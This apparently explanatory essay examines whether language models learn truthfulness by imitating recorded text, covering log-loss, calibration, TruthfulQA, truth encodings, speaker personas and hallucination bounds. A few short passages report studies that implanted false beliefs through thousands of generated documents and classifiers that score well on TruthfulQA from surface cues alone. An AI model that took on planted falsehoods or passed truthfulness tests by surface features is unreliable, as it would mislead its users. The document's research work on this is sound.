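# Learning to tell the truth by imitating recorded interactions: what can and cannot be achieved

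## Imitation, interaction histories and what it means to be truthful

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers train it on a large amount of existing writing, adjusting its internal settings until it gives high probability to what the writers wrote next. To get answers or actions from the model, they sample a next piece from its probabilities, add it to the text, and repeat. Most commercial systems then go through further training that uses a score to reward good answers. Before this further training, the model has learned only to continue records of how people or other systems behaved, and it is not obvious that this should make it tell the truth.

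Imitation learning means learning to act from records of someone else's actions, and it is decades older than today's language models. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists self-driving cars (1988) and helicopter flight (2004) among the method's early uses and treats text generation as a further case. Part of its appeal is that showing a robot how to grasp a cup is much easier than writing down a score that captures a good grasp. Truth-telling looks similar, because there are vast records of knowledgeable people answering questions but nobody has a general-purpose score for truth.

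### Histories, prediction and imitation

An interaction history is a record of alternating actions and observations, written a1, o1, a2, o2, .... An action is something the agent says or does, and an observation is what it receives from a user or from the world. In the log of a telephone helpline, the adviser's replies are the actions and the callers' messages are the observations. The demonstrator is the person or system whose actions are recorded.

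*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two uses of a model fitted to such histories, prediction and imitation. An onlooker can use the model to predict the demonstrator, because it gives P(next action | history), the probability of each action the demonstrator might take next, given the history so far. A developer can also use it for imitation, also called behaviour cloning, by putting the model in the demonstrator's place. The model then samples an action from those same probabilities, the user or the world responds, both are added to the history, and the cycle repeats. Imitation does not guarantee good behaviour. In the setting of Foster and colleagues, the demonstrator can be anyone, competent or not, and the learner aims to do about as well.

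Training fits the model to the recorded actions by reducing its total log-loss. The loss for each action is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, the loss is zero if that probability was 1, about 0.69 if it was 1/2, and about 4.6 if it was 1/100. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which studies language models that navigate websites and operate software tools, uses the same objective for imitation. It sums −log π(a | s) over recorded pairs of a situation s and the demonstrator's action a, where π is the model's policy, its rule for choosing actions.

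### Why the best predictor reproduces frequencies

Suppose that many histories contain the same question, with nothing else to tell them apart, and that 70% of the recorded answers are X and 30% are Z. The model gives probability q to X and 1 − q to Z. Its average penalty is

L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7. The average penalty there is 0.61, compared with 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.76 at q = 0.9 and 1.39 at q = 0.99. A model that gave X probability 1 would incur an infinite penalty the first time Z turned up. The 2023 textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* proves that, for any yes-or-no outcome, the expected logarithmic score is best only at the true frequency. Scores with this property are called "strictly proper". *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) says that proper scores in general encourage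 forecasters to be honest, because they expect to do no better by quoting anything other than their actual probabilities.

The formula does not include whether X is true. If X is true, a model that always answered X would be more truthful than the best predictor but have a worse loss. If X is false, the best predictor gives the false answer 70% of the time. More data only makes the estimate of that 70% more precise, and a larger model fits the same number. A developer could make the model always output its most probable answer instead of sampling, but it would then give the majority answer every time, which helps only where the majority is right.

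In the theory of scoring rules, a forecaster predicts an event such as rain, but the event in the training data is that somebody wrote something. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a proposal for a safer kind of AI, argues that outside formal science, most data show that someone made a claim but not whether the claim is true. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) puts imitation of human text on the web first in its list of techniques that may lead to non-truthful AI. Its example is GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which would repeat the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. In controlled experiments, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. When the incorrect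 solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the models gave the correct ones between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability, close to the 50% expected from pure frequency matching.

### Truthful, honest and calibrated

A model is truthful if its statements match the world, and honest if they match its beliefs. Evans and colleagues call a system "undeluded" if its beliefs are true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs is not.

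*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines truthfulness and honesty using two causal models of the same situation. One model describes the actual situation, and the other describes what the agent believes about it. Each question is about the value of a variable, such as whether the sun was shining. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value. It is honest if no other value is more probable under the agent's model, given what the agent has observed. An agent is truthful or honest only if all its answers are, under every change in the conditions, including changes absent from its training.

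Their example of an honest falsehood is a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. The linesmen wrongly report an offside, and the referee calls it. Nobody in the referee's position could have done better. A second referee wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, so he disregards their accurate report and disallows a good goal. That call is also honest, but this referee had sufficient evidence and made the error because of his false belief.

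Sartre's story *The Wall*, described in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how a true statement can be dishonest. Fascist guards interrogate a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins, but tells the guards that he is in the cemetery to mislead them. Gris happens to be there, so Ibbieta's statement is true even though he lied.

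Truthfulness and honesty can coincide. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, if an agent's observations are enough to settle the answer and the agent is capable enough, its best guesses are always correct, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. This capability condition is demanding because it requires near-optimal performance under any shift in the environment, which a low log-loss on a fixed set of records does not establish. They also prove that training based only on feedback about behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent.

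This definition of honesty is thin. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, argue that a speaker can say only what she believes and still be dishonest. For example, Mary is asked whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She truthfully replies that he has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him last night. On their account, an act is honest insofar as it gives the other person reason to trust the speaker to cooperate, and Mary's reply fails that test. The objection seems right about ordinary honesty. The thin definition is still useful because we can ask whether a predictor's output matches its best guess.

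Even that requires a view on what a model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, takes a model's belief to be the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pressures it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. A pure imitator's 70% for X, however, is the probability that a recorded speaker would say X. The model might contain information from which X looks very unlikely to be true, and still correctly predict that most people will say it. Sampling X would then be excellent prediction, but it would be neither truthful nor honest.

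A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is correct, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are correct. The model can state this probability in words, or it can be estimated by sampling the model repeatedly. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, used sampling. They drew 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence, and checked whether that group's answer was right. Across more than 650 such evaluations, nearly all models that had only the initial prediction training were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with under a billion parameters.

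Log-loss helps to explain why. If a model were 70% confident on a class of questions but right on only 60% of them, a simple correction that lowered its confidence there would reduce the loss, and training should already have made it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such correction remains. The explanation also assumes, plausibly, that real training makes the easy corrections. It further requires that the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing, and calibration did break down on mathematics problems when models reasoned at length first. Calibration also depends on later training. In one family of models, fine-tuning on example responses left it fairly intact, but training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers damaged it badly.

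Calibration does not make a model truthful. The theorem concerns agreement with the answers in the data, so if the data are wrong, the model is calibrated to the errors. Calibration also does not make the model honest in the sense of Friedl and colleagues. Suppose the 70% is the model's degree of belief in X. The honest answer is then X every time, but a model that samples gives an answer it considers less likely three times in ten. A model that replied "X, with 70% probability" would report its belief faithfully but answer a different question. The paper notes that the definition of honesty has to change if a question asks for a degree of confidence instead of a best guess.

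### What "without reward" rules out and what it leaves open

A reward signal is a score for how good an action was, which training uses to make the model act that way more or less often. Pure imitation uses no reward signal and learns only from a fixed record of histories collected before training began. Many proposals that avoid reward still use more than a fixed record.

Labels are the clearest example of a truth signal, meaning information from outside the recorded text about whether a statement is true. A fact-checker can supply them by marking recorded statements as true or false. A model can be trained to predict these labels without any reward. It can also be rewarded with a point for each of its own answers that the checker marks true. The weather-reporting system that Friedl and colleagues use as an example learns this way. In both cases, the information about truth comes from the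 checker.

User corrections are harder to classify. A correction in an old conversation is part of the fixed record, but when a user corrects something the model itself said, the model's mistake has prompted new information. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a user who asks for a bare yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method compares the probability the model gave to each word of its reply with the probability it gives that word once the complaint is added to its input, and uses the difference as a learning signal. Although the user never supplied a score, the difference counts as a reward by the definition above, because it makes some words more likely in future and others less.

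Training on observed outcomes also teaches a model what actions lead to. Zhang and colleagues let a model try alternatives to the demonstrator's action at each step, such as entering an invalid date on a flight-booking site, and then train it to predict the result, such as an error message. The method uses no score, and it did better than imitation alone across eight environments. However, it needs a working environment in which the model can try actions.

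In what Foster and colleagues call online imitation learning, the model acts and a live demonstrator indicates, at every point the model reaches, what they would have done there. A stored log cannot provide this because, as Ortega and colleagues point out, once the model picks an action that differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer follows from what the model did.

Choosing which records to keep can also introduce an implicit reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) observes that deleting bad examples before ordinary fine-tuning amounts to weighting the examples by reward, with the bad ones at zero. A collection that contains only correct answers therefore depends on the judgment of whoever labeled them correct. Because such additions are easy to overlook, the description of each method below states what it adds to the fixed record.

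### The question in two parts

One part of the question is whether the truthful policy is the one that best predicts the recorded data. In the 70% example it is not, but that example removed every clue about who was speaking and allowed wrong answers into the record. The outcome may differ when the history identifies the speaker or when every recorded answer is correct.

The other part concerns whether a good predictor remains truthful in use. During training, the demonstrator produced every action in the history, but once the model is talking to someone, the earlier actions are its own. Ortega and colleagues argue that, without further assumptions, good prediction does not guarantee good action. They open with an imagined fast-food assistant that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer corrects it, saying the menu has tacos, and the assistant agrees, but when asked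 again it says cheeseburgers. They attribute such behaviour to self-delusion, in which the model treats its own statement as evidence about the world, as though someone who had seen the menu had made it. The problem disappears when the observations reveal everything relevant that the demonstrator knew, but it can be severe when they reveal little.

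## How the mix of facts, speakers and errors in the data decides what is learned

### The world distribution

Behind every recorded statement there were some facts, a situation that called for a remark, and a speaker who knew more or less about the matter. The world distribution is the joint probability distribution of facts, situations, speakers and statements from which the recorded histories come. The model sees only what the text reveals. For a perfect predictor, the probability of the next statement is an average over everyone who might be speaking:

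P(statement | history) = Σ P(speaker | history) × P(statement | speaker, history).

The facts affect this number only through what speakers say about them.

Two worlds could differ in whether a certain herb cures headaches, even though people write exactly the same things about it in both. Training on these identical records produces the same model, so if the model gives a definite answer about whether the herb works, that answer is false in one of the worlds. Saying that a model learned the truth by imitation is therefore a claim about the world distribution, namely that the statements this distribution makes probable, in the contexts where people will use the model, are also the true ones. A low training loss cannot confirm this, because the loss would be equally low in both worlds.

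### Falsehoods that many people repeat

Popular misconceptions are the obvious case where the probable statement is not the true one. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built a test around them, *TruthfulQA*, and distinguished two reasons for a false answer. The first is that the model has failed to learn the pattern in its data. GPT-3, for example, answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). A better predictor would make fewer such errors. The second is that the false answer has a high likelihood on the training distribution, so a better predictor should give it more often. They called such an answer an "imitative falsehood", and expected larger models to do worse on questions that invite one, a trend they called inverse scaling.

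The test has 817 questions in 38 categories. One question is whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror," while the largest repeated the superstition about seven years of bad luck.

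Parts of the design favoured small models. An answer such as "No comment" counted as truthful, and small models gave more uninformative answers. The researchers also tested candidate questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it reliably got right, which left 437. They drew on that experience to write the other 380. However, larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which allows no evasion, and they did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same syntax. Imitation of common errors seems the best explanation of the 2021 results.

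In January 2025, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reported that this trend seemed to have reversed, with scores now rising with model size even among base models, which have had only the initial prediction training. It was unclear whether this held for freely written answers. Scores may have risen because larger models, though they remember more myths, are also better at working out what kind of speaker a history implies. Base models still scored well below models of equal general ability that had further training for chat. The strongest chat model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance.

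Multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA have become hard to interpret. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The test's creators replaced that version with a choice between one true and one false answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of the new answers, including length, the number of negations and the rate of hedging words. It separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, again without the questions. Negation was by far the most useful feature, partly because the test is about misconceptions, and the truth is often that something does not happen. Namjoo and colleagues then removed the most revealing pairs, and the same features reached only 52.2% accuracy on the remaining 476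 of 790.

These surface cues can mislead. Namjoo and colleagues wrote new pairs in which the false answer was the long, hedged, negated one. A truth classifier built on the internal states of one small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, scored 26.7% on these pairs after training on the full test and 45.0% after training on the cleaned one, both below the 50% expected by chance. A system can therefore do well on truthful-looking text by learning its surface features.

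### When correct and incorrect answers are equally common

Researchers cannot tell why a model trained on web text answers correctly, because they do not know how often each answer occurs in that text. Krestnikov avoids this difficulty by training transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, only on paired solutions to mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect. The main corpus covers 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. In the random condition, each incorrect solution has its own arbitrary error, while in the coherent condition, all incorrect solutions to a given type of problem follow the same false rule.

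For each problem, a program lists every incorrect solution the error generator could have produced, 12 on average in the random condition, and computes

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + the sum of P(incorrect) over all listed solutions].

A model that only reproduced frequencies would score exactly 50%, however many forms the error could take. The table compares this share with the usual pairwise test, which counts how often the model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one incorrect solution. Sizes are in millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

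| Model size | Correct share, random errors | Pairwise test, random errors | Correct share, one coherent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5M | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12M | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26M | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86M | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86M parameters, the correct solution has a modest advantage over random errors. The pairwise test overstates this advantage about fourfold, putting it at 37 points above chance instead of 9. Suppose an error can take 12 forms and the model cannot predict which one goes with a given problem. If it only matches frequencies, it gives a probability of 50% to the correct solution and about 4% to each incorrect one. The correct solution then wins every pairwise comparison, even though the incorrect solutions together are just as probable.

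Models with fewer than 86M parameters show no preference for the correct solution, as measured by its share of the probability, but this does not mean they prefer errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus without errors, the correct share was 99.7% at 86M but only 64.1% at 3.5M, because the smallest model gave a third of the probability to solutions that never occurred. Probability lost this way could hide a small preference for correct solutions. On a different corpus, where each problem appeared with either a correct or an incorrect solution, the advantage for correct solutions was already present at 12M (57.6%) and reached 59.4% at 86M.

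Models of every size showed no preference for correct solutions over those that followed a coherent false rule. They favoured the correct solution in slightly under 50% of pairs because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings get more probability. Among problems with solutions of equal length, the share ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%. When false solutions outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80 to 20 it did so in 90%. The pairwise test is fair here because a coherent rule allows only one incorrect solution. Krestnikov also tried Wikipedia paragraphs in which every name was replaced according to a fixed scheme, such as changing each "France" to "Japan". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs did not favour the originals.

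Krestnikov no longer presents compression as a demonstrated explanation for this contrast, because two experiments designed to confirm it failed under the better measure. The first version of the work had argued that correct solutions all follow from one compact set of rules, while a model has to memorise random errors one by one. If training favours whatever compresses the data best, it should favour the truth over scattered errors but should not distinguish it from an equally compact false system. In the first experiment, moving from one false rule to two, chosen at random for each problem, raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79% but left the correct share at about 48%. In the second, a single false rule used 64 constants instead of one, which should have raised the correct share, but at 86M it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

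The share did depend on whether the model could learn which error would occur. Krestnikov kept the list of possible errors fixed, at about 17 per problem, and changed how the corpus chose among them. When the choice was random, the correct share was about 55%. When the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error, the share fell to about 43%. This held for models from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The drop does not show that the models came to prefer the false answer, since they may only have become less sure of the correct solution. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still had 65% of the probability when compared with the one chosen error alone.

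One exception was a single consistent rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation. It lost to the truth, with a correct share of 55.6% at 86M, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. Consistent falsehoods usually survive this kind of training, but nobody yet knows which properties of a rule determine whether it survives.

Scattered errors are less harmful than these modest shares suggest if the developer takes the model's most probable answer instead of sampling. Suppose speakers are right 40% of the time and their errors divide equally among six wrong answers. Each wrong answer then has a 10% share, so the true answer is the most probable even though most statements are false. If the mistaken speakers all gave the same wrong answer, it would have 60% and be the most probable instead. Krestnikov's models showed a difference of this kind when they wrote solutions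 by taking the most probable next character at each step. At 86M, the models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, while those trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%.

### Two kinds of speaker

Krestnikov's corpora give no clue to who wrote a solution, but real conversations and documents usually do. Suppose half the speakers are careful and half are careless, and their statements are true 95% and 40% of the time, respectively. Each history comes from one speaker, whose statements are independent given the speaker's type. With no context, the chance that the next statement is true is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 67.5%, and a model that samples from a perfect predictor is right that often.

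After k true statements by the same speaker, Bayes' rule gives

P(careful | k true statements) = 0.95^k / (0.95^k + 0.40^k).

| True statements so far | Chance that the speaker is careful | Chance that the next statement is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67.5% |
| 1 | 70% | 79% |
| 2 | 85% | 87% |
| 3 | 93% | 91% |

To make this update, the model has to distinguish true earlier statements from false ones. Their subject does not matter, so a true remark about rivers raises the chance of a true remark about vaccines. A model that has learned many separate facts can therefore predict better if it also computes one general quantity, roughly how accurate the speaker has been so far. If every question has one true and one false answer, the average log-loss is 0.63 for a predictor that ignores the speaker and 0.44 for one that is given the kind of speaker. Prediction training therefore favours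 computing this quantity, even if nobody labels any statement as true.

As true statements accumulate in the context, the chance that the model's next statement is true approaches 95% but never exceeds it, because the model is imitating careful speakers, who are right 95% of the time. One false statement at the start lowers the chance that the next is true to 44%, even if the model itself made the false statement. The model can also learn to rely on anything that correlates with care, such as formal spelling, in place of truth. If the second group were 95% consistent in a shared false doctrine instead of careless, the model could learn to tell the groups apart equally well, but the loss would not mark either group as correct.

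### How a network comes to encode truth

Earlier researchers had found that a weighted sum of a language model's internal numbers can often separate true statements from false ones. This "linear encoding" is surprising because the model never saw truth labels. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) proposed that it arises because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. They built a network small enough to show this happening.

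They looked for this clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event mentioned had happened. About 2.1% of the mentions with a definite label were marked false. Two mentions from the same article were both marked false in 0.09% of cases, twice the 0.044% expected if they were independent. This evidence is rather indirect, because a reporter who writes that a meeting did not take place has mentioned an event that didn't happen without saying anything false.

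Their artificial data show the mechanism more clearly. Each training example has four parts: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise the generator draws both at random from a list A of possible attributes. Suppose A is very long. A model that knows the facts but ignores the first pair gives the correct second attribute probability ρ and divides the remaining 1 − ρ among the others. Its average loss on the second attribute is

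−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log |A|.

Checking whether the first pair is correct shows whether the example is true or random. A model that does this has zero loss on true examples and a loss of log |A| on random ones, so its average loss is (1 − ρ) log |A|. Compared with not checking, this reduces the average loss by −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ), the uncertainty about whether the example is true. With natural logarithms, the reduction is 0.69 when half the examples are true and 0.056 when 99% are.

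Even this small benefit was enough for a network to learn to encode truth. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a single-layer network on 512 subjects, with ρ = 0.99, and it learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches it had memorised the facts, and it gave the correct second attribute nearly all the probability even in false examples. At around 7,500 batches, after about a million examples, a linear encoding of truth appeared abruptly. At roughly the same time, the network stopped predicting correct attributes after false ones. With ρ = 0.999 the encoding took longer to appear, and when every example was true it did not appear at all.

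The network detects truth by learning internal vectors for a subject and its correct attribute that nearly cancel when it averages them. A wrong attribute leaves a longer vector. A later normalisation step rescales every vector to a standard length, which enlarges short vectors more than long ones. The prediction is therefore sharp after a true pair and spread out after a false one. In this setting, the true attribute is just the one that usually follows the subject in training. If most of the records repeated the same wrong attribute, the same circuit would encode agreement with the error.

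Larger models show part of the same behaviour. Ravfogel and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, what language someone speaks, after either two true sentences or two false ones. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after the false sentences. Adding the average difference between the model's internal states for true and false statements to its current state made the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences.

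A network trained on natural text can learn many features besides truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes two directions in a model's internal space. One separates true sentences from false ones regardless of wording, while the other reverses when the sentence contains a negation. At the seventh layer, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%, but by the middle layers the general one explained more. A classifier that uses an early layer may therefore be detecting the form of a sentence instead of its truth.

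Training does not steadily favour truth over such stand-ins either. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested many saved training stages of two families of openly documented models, OLMo3 and Apertus. They showed the model at each stage labelled examples of obviously true claims and obviously false ones, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". They then asked it to label common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than a year there. The models switched suddenly back and forth between labelling by what was true and by what sounded true. On a related test of whether a model does a subtraction or just continues a run of answers 1, 2, 3, the largest OLMo3 model's score went from 81% to 0% and back to 82% within about 40 billion words or word-pieces of training.

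The developers had shuffled the training data randomly, so its mix was the same throughout training. The world distribution determines what the best predictor would do, but a finite network can switch between relying on a shallow pattern and a deeper one while its overall loss hardly changes. Wen and colleagues found that larger models followed the deeper pattern more often, though they also switched on harder tasks.

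### Truthful personas

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar explanation, based on groups of speakers, before the one-layer network was built. It suggested that truthful sources such as the BBC and the *New York Times* share features, including a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and that a model represents these shared features as a "persona". The model could then infer the persona from a question and give the answer such a source would give.

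They first looked for signs of this in Alpaca, an early chat model. A simple classifier could predict somewhat better than chance whether Alpaca would answer a TruthfulQA question truthfully, using the model's internal state after it had read the question but before it answered. They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions. An automated judge rated 74% of its answers to the remaining questions as truthful, up from 39% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on false answers instead lowered the rate to 10%. The remaining questions were factually unrelated to the training questions, so the model had not simply learned their answers. The fine-tuning added a truth signal to imitation, because somebody had chosen which answers to train on.

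Given the surface patterns that Namjoo and colleagues found, Alpaca could simply have learned that right answers in this test often contain a "no", as Joshi and colleagues mention. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, the share of answers that human judges rated true rose only from 54% to 59% after training on true answers, well within the margin of error. The fall to 31% after training on false answers was clearer. These results show that something general changed, but they don't show that it was a concept of truth.

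Their arithmetic experiment is more informative, because they controlled who said what. The training data consisted of equations, each labelled with its speaker. Each of the four operators had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. A speaker who was truthful about an operator used its true meaning 80% to 100% of the time, and one who was untruthful about it did so at most 20% of the time. In one version of the data, speakers A and B were truthful about all four operators and C about none. In the other, each of the three was truthful about only two operators, with little overlap. Four more speakers appeared in the data with only three of the operators, and the experiment tested how the model would complete their equations with the fourth.

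When the data included a consistent group of truthful speakers, the model gave true answers on the fourth operator for a newcomer who had been truthful on the other three, and false answers for one who had not. Without such a group, it gave false answers on the fourth operator even for the truthful newcomer. The model had seen the true meaning of every operator in both versions, but in the second it lacked evidence that people who are right about one thing tend to be right about others.

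### Learned trust in sources

In these experiments, the model uses a speaker's record to predict what that speaker will say next. A stronger kind of trust would affect what the model itself comes to treat as fact. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested for this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first released in 2023). They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", in which "xyz" is an alias for Cleopatra and "qwerty" is a random tag that marks the source. The training set also contained questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag always agreed with those answers (for example, that xyz was a queen), and definitions with the other tag never did.

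They then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, each with one of the two tags but without any questions. The model answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had the reliable source's tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions. It became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew as the tags became more reliable. When a tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether the definition fitted the answers it had seen.

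It is unclear how far this amounts to trust. When asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to believe the reliable one. The experiments also used only artificial data, with an explicit source tag that was always in the same place.

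Later experiments with more natural text show that a model can learn false claims from documents alone. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 generated documents that supported a false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model often learned plausible falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air, well enough to use them in related tasks and defend them in arguments. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity, were much more fragile. They seem to have been fragile because they conflicted with many other things the model had learned.

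The sources named in a prompt affect which claims a model favours. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 models conflicting information from invented sources and found that they favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the less credible source was enough to reverse this preference. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy, models did fairly well at choosing between a good and a bad source that contradicted each other. But when they were given only untrustworthy text and told to ignore it, every model still repeated it more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always. These results show that models can often tell good sources from bad ones and still copy the bad ones, but they do not isolate what imitation taught, because many of the models had further training afterwards.

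### From encoding truth to stating it

Pure imitation favours true statements only if the errors in the records lack structure that the model can learn, or if the records show in context which speakers are reliable. When errors are scattered, true answers have a modest advantage if the model samples its answers and a larger one if it outputs its most probable answer. Showing which speakers are reliable can help more, provided that the same people tend to be right about many subjects and that the model has some way to identify what is right. In the experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues, the model could do this because the correct attribute was the usual one. A large community with a consistent false doctrine meets neither condition, because its errors are learnable and its members vouch for one another.

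Even with ideal records, a model can represent the truth perfectly and still say something false. In the two-speaker example, when the history clearly comes from a careless speaker, the best predictor uses the truth or falsity of the earlier statements to predict that the next will probably be false, so it gives a false statement 60% of the time. Representing the truth accurately improves its imitation of unreliable people as much as its imitation of reliable ones. Joshi and colleagues found direct signs of this in their arithmetic model. From the model's internal state just before it answered, a simple classifier could recover the true result in at least 92% of cases and the false result in at least 79%, whichever kind of speaker the model was imitating. The model had apparently computed both answers and then produced the one that matched the speaker.

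Experiments that change a model's internal state give mixed evidence on whether its encoding of truth drives its answers. Ravfogel and colleagues' change to Llama-3-8B favoured correct answers, but they tested it on only one kind of fact. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares truth directions specific to one domain with a direction that works across domains. Shifting a model's internal state along the domain-specific directions raised its confidence in correct answers, but shifting it along the general direction made performance slightly worse. A model may therefore have a general encoding of truth that has little influence on what it says.

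A developer who wants true answers from an imitator can start the history with text that only a careful speaker would write. In the example, this raises the proportion of true answers from 67.5% to as much as 95%. The remaining errors are the ones careful people make, and the imitator will make them at the same rate unless the records also label facts separately from people's claims.

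## What can be learned from true examples alone

The careful speakers in the two-speaker example were still wrong 5% of the time. Suppose a developer could remove even those errors and train a model on records in which every statement is true. If the model matched the distribution behind these records exactly, it would never produce a false statement, because false statements would have probability zero. But training uses only a finite sample, and the model can only repeat statements from that sample unless it gives some probability to others, some of which will be false. How much this matters depends on the model's task, and theorists who studied different tasks have reached very different conclusions.

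### Why a good predictor of true statements still makes errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations would appear even if the training text contained no errors, because producing true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones.

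To make this precise, they divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training distribution p contains only valid ones. They then imagine a test in which half the statements come from p and half are errors picked at random from E, and a judge has to say which are valid. Any language model can act as the judge, if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The model's rate of false statements then satisfies

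err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_judge is the share of test statements that it misjudges. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in p.

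To prove the inequality, let A be the set of statements above the threshold. The judge errs on valid statements outside A and on errors inside it, so twice its error rate is the share of p outside A plus the fraction of E inside A. The fraction of E inside A is at most the probability that the model generates one of those errors, since each has a probability above 1/|E|. The share of p outside A is within δ of the probability that the model generates something outside A. That probability is at most the probability of generating an error outside A plus |V|/|E|, since there are at most |V| valid statements outside A and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Adding these bounds gives the inequality.

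If the records never mention a person, a calibrated model can only give each possible birthday a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half the test. The bound on the model's error rate is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and its actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

The theorem leaves room for models that never err, but ordinary prediction training pushes away from them. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never err, but if nobody in the records replies that way, its δ is 1 and the bound rules nothing out. A model that only repeated its records would not err either, and its δ would be the share of p missing from the records. Both are poor predictors. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the log-loss when a single factor scales the model's probabilities for everything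 in A. Training should therefore bring δ close to zero, as in the calibration argument of Nakkiran and colleagues.

### Facts that appear only once

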